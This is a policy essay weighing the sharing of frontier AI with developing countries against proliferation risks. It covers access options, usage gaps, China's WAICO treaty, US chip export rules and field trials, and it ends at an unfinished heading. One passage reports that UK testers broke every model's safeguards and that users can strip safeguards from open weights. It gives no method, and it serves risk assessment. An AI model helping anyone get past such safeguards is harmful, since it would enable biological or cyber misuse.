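# Should frontier AI capabilities be shared with developing countries despite proliferation risks?

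## What can be shared, who has it now, and what proliferation means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers release only to selected users. A few companies in the United States and China build these models and control most of the chips that run them. China, many developing countries and UN bodies argue that access should be wider. Security and safety advocates, most of them Western, respond that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities or let advanced chips reach a rival. Others would share frontier AI under certain conditions. The dispute is hard to follow because "sharing AI" can mean anything from a chatbot account to a data centre, and "proliferation" covers several largely unrelated dangers.

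Ethiopia's health ministry, for example, might get cheap access to an American model for rural nurses to consult. Indonesia might buy a few thousand advanced chips for a data centre near Jakarta, or rent the same chips in somebody else's building. Developers in both countries can already download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. Either government might also just receive money. But the security services could use a model against dissidents, the Jakarta chips could end up serving a Chinese company that US law bars from buying them, or a criminal gang could use a model to break into banks. For Ethiopia, another risk is that the supplier cuts off the nurses after the clinics have come to depend on the model.

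### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen international access to what AI produces. The paper, led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, sorts these efforts by what is shared: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

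Development resources are compute (the processing power of advanced chips, owned or rented), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They are expensive, and each is of little use without the others. The compute for training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology, about a tenth of the cost of GPT-4's compute. Skilled people are even harder to share because they can move abroad. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

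Finished systems can be shared in two ways. With controlled access, the user sends requests to a model on its developer's servers, and the developer can vet users, watch for abuse and close accounts. With open weights, the user has a copy of the model itself. India's government has built part of its national AI programme on open models because local developers can adapt them without asking permission.

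Developing countries could receive financial proceeds as a share of company profits or as tax revenue passed on through foreign aid. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the odds are poor. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so a poor country has little reason to trust a larger promise from the same donors.

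For the proliferation question, the practical differences among these options matter more than the categories.

| What is shared | What the recipient can do | Whether the supplier can withdraw it | What misuse it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train, adapt and run any model the hardware can handle, under its own rules | Not once the chips are installed, though the supplier can refuse further sales and support | Unmonitored training or surveillance; resale or remote rental to a prohibited user |
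| Rented compute | Much the same, within the contract | Yes, quickly | Harmful projects that the provider fails to notice; rental through a front company |
| Controlled access | Use the model and build applications on it, with limited changes | Yes, down to a single user | Whatever gets past the safeguards and the monitoring |
| Open weights | Run and modify the model privately, even offline | No | Anything the model can do, once someone has removed its safeguards |
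| Money | Buy any of the above, or power lines instead | Future payments only | Corruption, or purchase of whatever the market will sell |

Rented compute looks like the best option here because it gives the recipient nearly the freedom of owning chips, and the provider can scale it down or stop it. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads to catch the training of high-risk models. But withdrawing access does not recover what a user has already obtained. A customer who has trained a model on rented chips can copy it out before the contract ends, and closing an account stops further questions but leaves the user with the earlier answers. Supplying chips may become easier to reverse than the table shows if designers can build remote controls into the hardware, though Dennis and colleagues think this idea still needs substantial research.

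Suppliers see the power to withdraw access as a safety measure, but a government that has moved its tax office or its clinics onto a foreign model sees it as a threat. Dennis and colleagues describe how a supplier state could let this dependence grow, then make continued access conditional on some unrelated policy. No technical fix removes the threat, because a supplier that can cut off a government for misbehaving can also cut off one that merely refuses its demands.

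### Three fears under one word

In this debate, proliferation means the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to states or groups that might misuse them or fail to secure them. People often use the word for only one of three cases.

Sometimes the worry about proliferation is about the recipient government itself. Advanced AI could help a state run more intrusive surveillance or develop weapons. Vetting individual users doesn't help, because the government is the user and will pass any check it administers. Suppliers might reduce this risk by choosing recipients carefully, limiting what they get, monitoring how they use it and keeping the ability to cut off access. Chips and open weights are the worrying items because the supplier has no ongoing access to cut off once it has handed them over.

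Much of the American discussion of proliferation is about diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled chips, or remote use of them, to a prohibited one, chiefly a company in China. Export controls, the laws that require a government licence before listed goods or technology go to certain countries, exist largely to prevent this. Indonesia could be a well-intentioned democracy and still pose this risk if a customer of a local data-centre firm lied about his identity. The remedies are inspections, records of where each chip is, and identity checks on people who rent compute, similar to those used in customs and banking. The concern hardly applies to open weights, because people in Beijing can already download them for free.

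Leaving Ethiopia out of a sharing scheme would not keep open-weight models from criminals and terrorists. A gang in Rotterdam can download one at the same moment as a hospital in Addis Ababa. The risk from these groups depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, how well the safeguards resist tampering, and whether anyone can steal a model that its owner meant to keep private. Sharing does add to the risk of theft, since every extra data centre that holds a valuable model is another place to steal it from. Developing countries have their own reasons to care about this kind of proliferation. The harm from a biological attack would cross borders, and Dennis and colleagues point out that poorer countries, with fewer resources to respond, could suffer most.

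Dennis and colleagues also discuss a risk that doesn't require anyone to intend harm. More developers at the frontier could mean more pressure on each of them to skimp on safety testing and release first. This risk applies to a country building its own frontier model, but hardly to one buying access for its nurses.

### Who has what now

Compute is the most unevenly distributed. The United States and China control far more of it than any other country, and the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) describes high-income countries as dominant in AI infrastructure, innovation and start-up funding. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a summary of regional data from October 2026. Only 5% of the region's data centres are fit for AI work.

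AI use is spread more evenly across countries than AI ownership. The World Bank reported that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Low-income countries produced very little of it.

Microsoft publishes the best regular measurements, though it groups countries into a Global North and a Global South rather than by income. It estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used any generative AI product in a given period, based on usage data from its own software, corrected for market share and internet access. The table's first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on Microsoft's next edition.

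| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio in the last column has hardly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, use grew slightly faster in the South than in the North, relative to where each started. Use seems to be growing at about the same rate in both, from very different levels. That gives little reason to expect the South to catch up by itself, but it isn't evidence that the South is falling ever further behind.

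A good part of the gap in AI use between North and South comes from internet access. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Among people who are online, about 31% in the North use AI and about 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.8 when everyone is counted. This calculation is rough, since Microsoft already uses internet access in making its estimates, but it suggests that a cable or a cheaper phone would help many people more than a better model.

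The averages also hide large differences between countries. iAfrica, reporting Microsoft's first-quarter data, gives 23.1% for South Africa, 14.8% for Egypt and 10.1% for Nigeria. The United Arab Emirates led the world at 70.1%, while the United States, home of most frontier models, came 21st with 31.3%. Evidently a country can use AI heavily without making it. These figures all count a person who asked a free chatbot one question the same as an engineer who works with a frontier model all day, so they can't show who has the strongest systems.

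### Whether AI will widen the income gap

The case for sharing gets stronger if AI makes rich countries richer and leaves the rest where they are. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund, provides the clearest estimate of that gap. It finds that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. The estimate comes from a model of the world economy, divided into sectors, in which groups of countries differ in how exposed their industries are to AI, how prepared they are to adopt it, and how good their access is to data and technology.

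The result depends on those three inputs. Present-day AI helps most with work done on computers, so it has less to speed up in an economy of small farms, even if every farmer has a free subscription. If AI became very good at running machines or giving farming advice, the exposure figures would need to be recalculated. The result is also a gap between gains. Suppose AI raised output by 4% in a rich country and 2% in a poor one (invented numbers). Both would be better off, and the ratio between their incomes would grow by about 2%, which is small compared with the existing gap.

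Cerutti and colleagues also find that better preparedness and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

The World Bank bases its reasoning on adoption rather than a growth forecast. In its October 2026 summary, it argues that cloud services have made powerful tools cheap and widely available, so the main bottleneck is no longer technology but a lack of electricity, organised data, skills and competent management. About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced uses. The Bank expects most developing countries to gain more from small, specialised tools in local languages than from building frontier models. This seems right for a crop-advice service, but it assumes that foreign suppliers will keep selling powerful models to everyone, which the proliferation debate puts in doubt.

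Poorer countries have generally been catching up with richer ones since 2000, according to *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. AI could interrupt that, though the Center calls the overall effect highly uncertain.

### What a month of use costs

In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues priced a month of moderate use of a leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about $18. That paid for sending the model one million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) and getting one million back, or roughly 33 exchanges a day of a thousand tokens each way. The $18 was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

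Those percentages imply a monthly GDP per person of about $200 in India and $106 in Ethiopia, which readers can use to redo the calculation with current prices. If an expensive frontier model costs $30 and a cheap open-weight model hosted by a company costs $1, the frontier model would take 15% of monthly GDP per person in India and 28% in Ethiopia. The open-weight model would take 0.5% and just under 1%. The weights are free in both countries. The $1 covers the chips and electricity needed to run them, so anyone without chips still has to rent them.

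Prices per token have been falling fast, but people are also using more tokens. An AI agent working through a long programming task by itself can use far more than a person chatting. A developer in Addis Ababa whose agents used fifty times the GovAI amount would owe $900 a month at the 2025 price, over eight times Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person.

Frontier models are much more affordable for a public service. At the 2025 price, an exchange of a thousand tokens each way cost less than two cents, so a clinic whose nurses asked a hundred questions a day would have paid $1.80 a day, which a health ministry or a donor could plausibly afford. Frontier prices instead shut out the local programmers and small firms who would build things with the models, and flat worldwide pricing is hard on them. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription took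 at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues considered regional discounts but weren't hopeful, because customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price and some developers were already losing money.

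## The case for sharing with developing countries

Governments of developing countries argue for sharing frontier AI on grounds of fairness, development and self-determination, and they claim a right to a say over a technology whose risks they will share. Cheaper subscriptions would meet only part of what they are asking for.

One argument for sharing is fairness. AI companies trained their models on writing, pictures and code from all over the world, so people everywhere helped to make them, mostly without knowing it. China's president, Xi Jinping, came close to making this argument in a speech in Shanghai when he called AI "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" (*Full text*, 2026). He also warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", meaning that countries which missed earlier industrial revolutions could now miss another.

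Another argument for sharing is self-determination, since a government that rents all its AI from abroad can't decide much about it. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, China said that every country has a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". UN Secretary-General António Guterres also argues for giving countries a voice, saying in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that "every nation needs a seat at the table." For example, a deepfake can disrupt an election in Senegal, and a pathogen designed with AI could reach Dakar, but the Senegalese have no say over which safety tests companies run in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

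These arguments support different remedies. If everybody's writing went into the models, the companies may owe everybody something, but they could pay in money. The development argument supports whatever raises incomes, which in some places will be a power line rather than AI. Self-determination requires chips, weights and trained engineers inside the country. Giving developing countries a say in decisions about AI requires no technology transfer. Someone could therefore accept all of these arguments and still oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

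### What China has asked for

China's wording has changed considerably since 2023, and it became softer when other governments had to agree to it. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposed that all countries, whatever their size or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It called for AI technology to be made publicly available on open-source terms. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to American export controls, which Washington had tightened that week.

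China then took the idea to the UN. More than 140 countries sponsored its resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't cover military AI. It replaces the earlier language on coercive measures with a vaguer concern about "actions inconsistent with international law", and it mentions the risks of open-source AI as well as the benefits. It encourages governments to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so suppliers can refuse.

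The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has more practical detail. In it, China urged leading AI countries to build infrastructure, laboratories and data sets jointly with developing ones, and to assist the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It named the UN as the "main channel" for this work. But it asked only for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" without defining "sensitive", so the request could be read as compatible with American export controls.

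The fourth text is the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed its articles. WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai and deal only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build up their skills, infrastructure, data and institutions, coordinate technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. Its council will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of members voting. Any state may apply. Members pay annual dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the council can also accept money from companies and individuals.

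WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the Chinese state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Iran among the countries that signed at the end of July. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first to ratify, so two more ratifications were still needed.

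In the first three texts, no government commits to providing chips or models. In the fourth, the strongest obligation Magliveras describes is to pay dues.

### What has arrived so far

In his July speech, Xi made promises specific enough for outsiders to count. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. It will also set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

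Five thousand places comes to 1,000 a year, or only seven or eight people per country per year if spread over roughly 130 developing countries. China began quickly. 万 and 邵 (2026), in *外交部：愿同各方共同努力，让人工智能产生持续价值*, reported a seminar at Peking University from 7 to 12 September, held to start carrying out the pledge. Six days could be useful to an official who has to write an AI procurement policy, but it is too short for anyone to learn to train a model.

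Some of the rest predates WAICO. Arindrajit Basu's *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, mentions a China–BRICS AI centre that opened in Shanghai in January 2025 and another centre with Laos. Veronika Blablová, writing in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, concludes that WAICO is so far mostly a container for work China was already doing with individual countries. Chinese government departments issued a further plan in July that covers eight areas, including better access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). If that access comes, it would matter more to most recipients than seminars.

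### The charge that Beijing wants influence

Basu expects China to settle positions with friendly governments in WAICO and then present them at the UN as a bloc. He argues that Beijing uses both technology exports and diplomacy to pursue global rules that favour state control over individual rights. Audrye Wong and Fedasiuk's concern in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) is more commercial. They worry that as Chinese standards spread, Chinese firms will find it easier to sell their models abroad and American firms will face higher costs.

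Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system, which seems inconsistent with China's description of the UN as the "main channel" a year earlier. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, sees a pattern of parallel institutions under Chinese leadership. He adds that WAICO can be effective without replacing anything, because training officials and setting standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal.

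WAICO's defenders can answer that its treaty lists convergence with the UN process among the organisation's functions, and that Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua, which is not a neutral source, quoted him calling the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Defenders can add that the United States wants influence too. Basu himself quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, telling a summit in New Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

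The criticism of Beijing's motives is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether Togo's digital minister should sign the treaty. A flood warning works just as well if China supplied it in the hope of winning a vote at the United Nations. The minister would need to know whether Togo could leave. A member can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but a ministry that has built its systems around one supplier's cloud and engineers will find it harder to replace that supplier than to give notice.

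Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries hadn't backed China's proposed institutions. That part of his argument is out of date, because 29 governments signed a treaty two months later. He also observed more broadly that developing countries take what is useful from several powers and avoid endorsing anyone's ideology. That still fits, since the treaty obliges its signatories to very little.

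### Others who make the demand

The UN has made much of the same case without China's complaints about the United States. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by its advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. It recommended a global fund to pay for compute, data and training. Unlike China's offer, a pooled fund would have the advantage that no single donor could threaten to stop the money because of a dispute over Taiwan.

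Governments took up the cheaper recommendations. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. On the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026, the same month as the WAICO signing. Magliveras harshly criticizes the whole UN effort, saying it cannot produce binding rules. That may be fair, but most of these countries needed binding rules less than they needed chips, which they still lacked in 2026 despite having a seat in the discussion.

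India wants its own AI capabilities, and its government rents subsidised chips to local researchers and start-ups. When it hosted the AI summit in February 2026, it promoted a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy emphasises African data, languages and skills, and African governments meeting in Kigali in 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund from public, private and philanthropic sources. The BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, called for UN-centred governance of AI and wider access to it in a July 2025 statement. Its leaders also wanted fair payment for the owners of data and creative work used in AI. China's own texts largely omit this demand, which would require Chinese developers to pay too.

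US policy has strengthened all these arguments. Blablová notes that in 2026 the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and she thinks such reversals make China look like the steadier supplier. The requirement also showed how much foreign businesses built on those models, in Nairobi for example, depend on US decisions.

### Open weights as the way in

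Open-weight models seem to address developing countries' fear of losing access, since nobody can take back a downloaded copy. An Ethiopian university could adapt one to Amharic and keep patient records on its own machines. Even a country without suitable chips benefits, because any hosting company can run the same model. If one host raises its prices or closes the account, the customer can switch to another and keep the same software.

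Chinese models are good enough to make access to them valuable. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it third in one capability ranking, behind two Claude models, and described it as much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly a billion downloads in total.

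That download count includes repeat and automated downloads, and a worldwide total can't show how many reached Ghana. Microsoft's usage estimates are more useful here. At the start of 2026, Microsoft estimated that use of DeepSeek, an AI from another Chinese developer, was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. But much of that use is probably through DeepSeek's free chatbot, which runs on the company's servers and which the company can shut down. The estimates are therefore better evidence that Africans want free AI than of how many are running their own.

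Running the largest open models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone fill ten of them. Each chip costs upwards of $30,000, so running this free model takes at least $300,000 of hardware, plus reliable electricity and someone who can maintain the system. Smaller open models run on a laptop, and those are the ones most developing countries can run themselves.

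The supply of new open models isn't guaranteed either. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Blocking downloads would be roughly what Beijing has accused Washington of doing since 2023. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adds in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection from a Stanford University project, that frontier training costs so much that companies will want to charge for the results, and that stronger models are riskier to publish. She nonetheless took Xi's speech as a sign that China wasn't ready to abandon open source. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, points out that a developer can't charge much for a model anyone can run, but someone still has to fund the next one.

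### The colonialism critique

Some scholars from the Global South question the premise of this debate. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that imported AI reflects the assumptions of the societies that built it, crowds out local products, and leaves African countries dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. She wrote that companies present this as help, much as colonial powers did. The labour behind the models also fits her description. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

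Birhane was writing mainly about Western companies, before open weights were an important part of the debate, but her argument also applies to open weights. A country that receives weights without compute, data or skills has a finished product that it can't repair or replace. It will depend on developers in Hangzhou for new versions, as it once depended on developers in California. Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a chance for Beijing to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". Basu warns that a Chinese model might refuse to discuss the right to protest wherever people use it. A skilled team with the weights can train much of that behaviour out, but a ministry without such a team will get a censored model.

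The logical response to this critique is to share more of what lets people build AI themselves, namely paid work on local-language data, university posts, and compute that local researchers control, though the critique is sometimes used to argue for sharing less. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has been building data sets and translation tools for African languages on that principle. The critique is a strong objection to treating downloadable models as a development policy in themselves. It is less persuasive as an objection to a nurse using a foreign model that helps her patients now, because they would go without that help while she waited for a domestic one.

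### Whether poorer countries need the frontier itself

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tested an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in early 2025. The software checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Their patients, however, were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI staff were among the researchers, which is a reason for some caution. The software also wasn't enough by itself, so Penda had to coach its clinicians and track whether they acted on the warnings.

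In Benin City, Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested after-school tutoring for a World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. For six weeks in mid-2024, secondary-school pupils worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. On a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, the pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations above a randomly chosen comparison group. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile, a large gain for six weeks. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the additional hours with a teacher.

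The results from Kenyan small businesses are less encouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) describes a trial with 640 owners in which a randomly chosen group got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no effect on their revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups had the same model, so the difference came partly from the owners and their circumstances.

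By December 2026, GPT-4 was more than three and a half years old and GPT-4o more than two and a half. Anyone can now download a better model than either. The two encouraging trials are therefore good evidence for getting AI into clinics and schools, but they don't show that frontier models are needed there. They also fit the World Bank's view that technology is no longer the main bottleneck. A health ministry with a million dollars to spend would probably get more from training and reliable connections than from upgrading to the best current model.

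None of these trials compared an old model with a new one, though, so we can only guess how much an upgrade would help. It could help a lot where the old models were weak. Larger models have generally been better at languages with little text online, and a chatbot that is fluent in English but poor at Hausa will be of little use to many of the people it is supposed to help. A stronger model might also give the struggling shopkeeper in Kenya advice she can safely follow. Scientists in Nairobi or Dhaka working on a new drug compete with laboratories that have the best systems, and defending a country's banks against AI-assisted hacking may also require frontier models.

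A model a year or two behind the frontier looks sufficient for ordinary public services, provided that someone keeps releasing such models. At present, that depends largely on a few Chinese companies that make little money from these releases, and on a government that has reportedly discussed stopping them.

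## The case for restricting chips and dangerous models

The case for restriction starts with the risk that a free model good enough for a clinic is also good enough for somebody planning an attack. Nobody can recall the model once it is released. If even a few people want to commit mass murder and lack only the skill, a system that supplies it will raise the number of attempts, and an epidemic started in one country won't stay there.

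*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this argument at length. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They start with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, but its attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a similar group with expert guidance from an AI could do far more harm, especially with a pathogen, because pathogens copy themselves.

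They would spread a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it has military uses. They think biology and critical infrastructure don't meet that condition. A new disease spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. Web browsers get security fixes constantly, but a water plant may run software that nobody has patched for years, because the plant can't stop or the supplier has gone out of business. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also doubt that defenders can out-build attackers in biology. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual international halt to frontier development.

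### What the tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which governments commissioned from an independent panel, said that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

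Being unable to rule out that AI models help novices doesn't show that they do. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference too small to show any effect from the models. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, the trial is a good reason not to treat a model's high score on a virology exam as proof that an amateur using it could do the laboratory work.

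Safeguards on hosted models are getting harder to break. The UK institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried, but they needed about ten minutes to get past one model's biology safeguards and over seven hours for a model released six months later. These improvements don't protect open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of defence, borrowed from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

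The outer layer of restrictions applies to chips. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were still there. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Chips could also use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could shut itself down.

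Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the Chinese state. They think that would be impractical, because American companies would have to expel much of their foreign talent to attempt it. They also think publishing the weights would be worse than a superpower stealing them, since terrorists are far more likely than governments to use a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

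The last layer covers the people who use hosted models. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter prompts and responses, and check users' identities so that a real virologist could still get help.

Very little of this is an argument against sharing with developing countries. The paper's "rogue actors" are terrorist groups and small pariah states. A Brazilian hospital chain could pass every check by declaring its chips and keeping them where it said it would.

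The uranium comparison is also limited because chip controls can restrict who trains the biggest models, but they are poor at stopping the discoveries that make training cheaper for everybody. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, an amount too small for any known method to detect reliably. Proving that an idea works at full scale usually takes much more.

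Anthropic supports strict chip controls mainly because of China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2025 essay that access to millions of chips would decide whether China could match the United States in AI and use that strength for military purposes. In April 2025, the company backed the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip controls. It asked for more enforcement money and a lower limit on the orders most countries could place without a licence. It also wanted Washington to let countries that signed security agreements obtain more chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain from the policy it recommends, just as Nvidia would gain from looser controls.

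### What the American rules do

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy practically none. Most countries, including nearly all developing ones, fell in between. Each of these could buy up to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting orders of fewer than about 1,700, and its government could raise the cap by agreement with Washington. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

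The rule's cap of 50,000 H100s, which would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, would not have affected Togo, but it would have hurt countries building data centres on a large scale. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, singled out Malaysia, India and Indonesia, among others, and warned that the rule might push such countries towards a Chinese alternative. That warning was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

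The Bureau of Industry and Security's replacement for the Diffusion Rule came out on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds most of the earlier rule, including the control on model weights, and adds two licence requirements.

One licence requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Indonesia more easily than an Indonesian company can. The exemption may matter more than the licence to a government that wants to own its AI infrastructure instead of renting it.

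The other requirement applies to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

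That is small by frontier standards but not trivial. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on chips with the same score as the H100. A customer just under the threshold could repeat that run in about five months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A customer therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading a job across linked buildings.

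Both requirements are meant to prevent diversion to China and other embargoed countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries, and it describes weapons and espionage that embargoed states might pursue with American computing power. It doesn't accuse Brazil or Thailand of planning anything. The rule would also do little to stop terrorists, since running even Kimi K3 takes only about ten data-centre chips. Defending the November rule by citing bioweapons therefore misapplies the best argument for a different policy.

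Kenya and Ghana are on none of the lists, so the rule doesn't restrict their purchases. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti and South Sudan are in the same arms-embargo group as China, so their companies face the same restrictions as Chinese ones, even though no one expects Haiti to train a frontier model soon.

### Nineteen days in June

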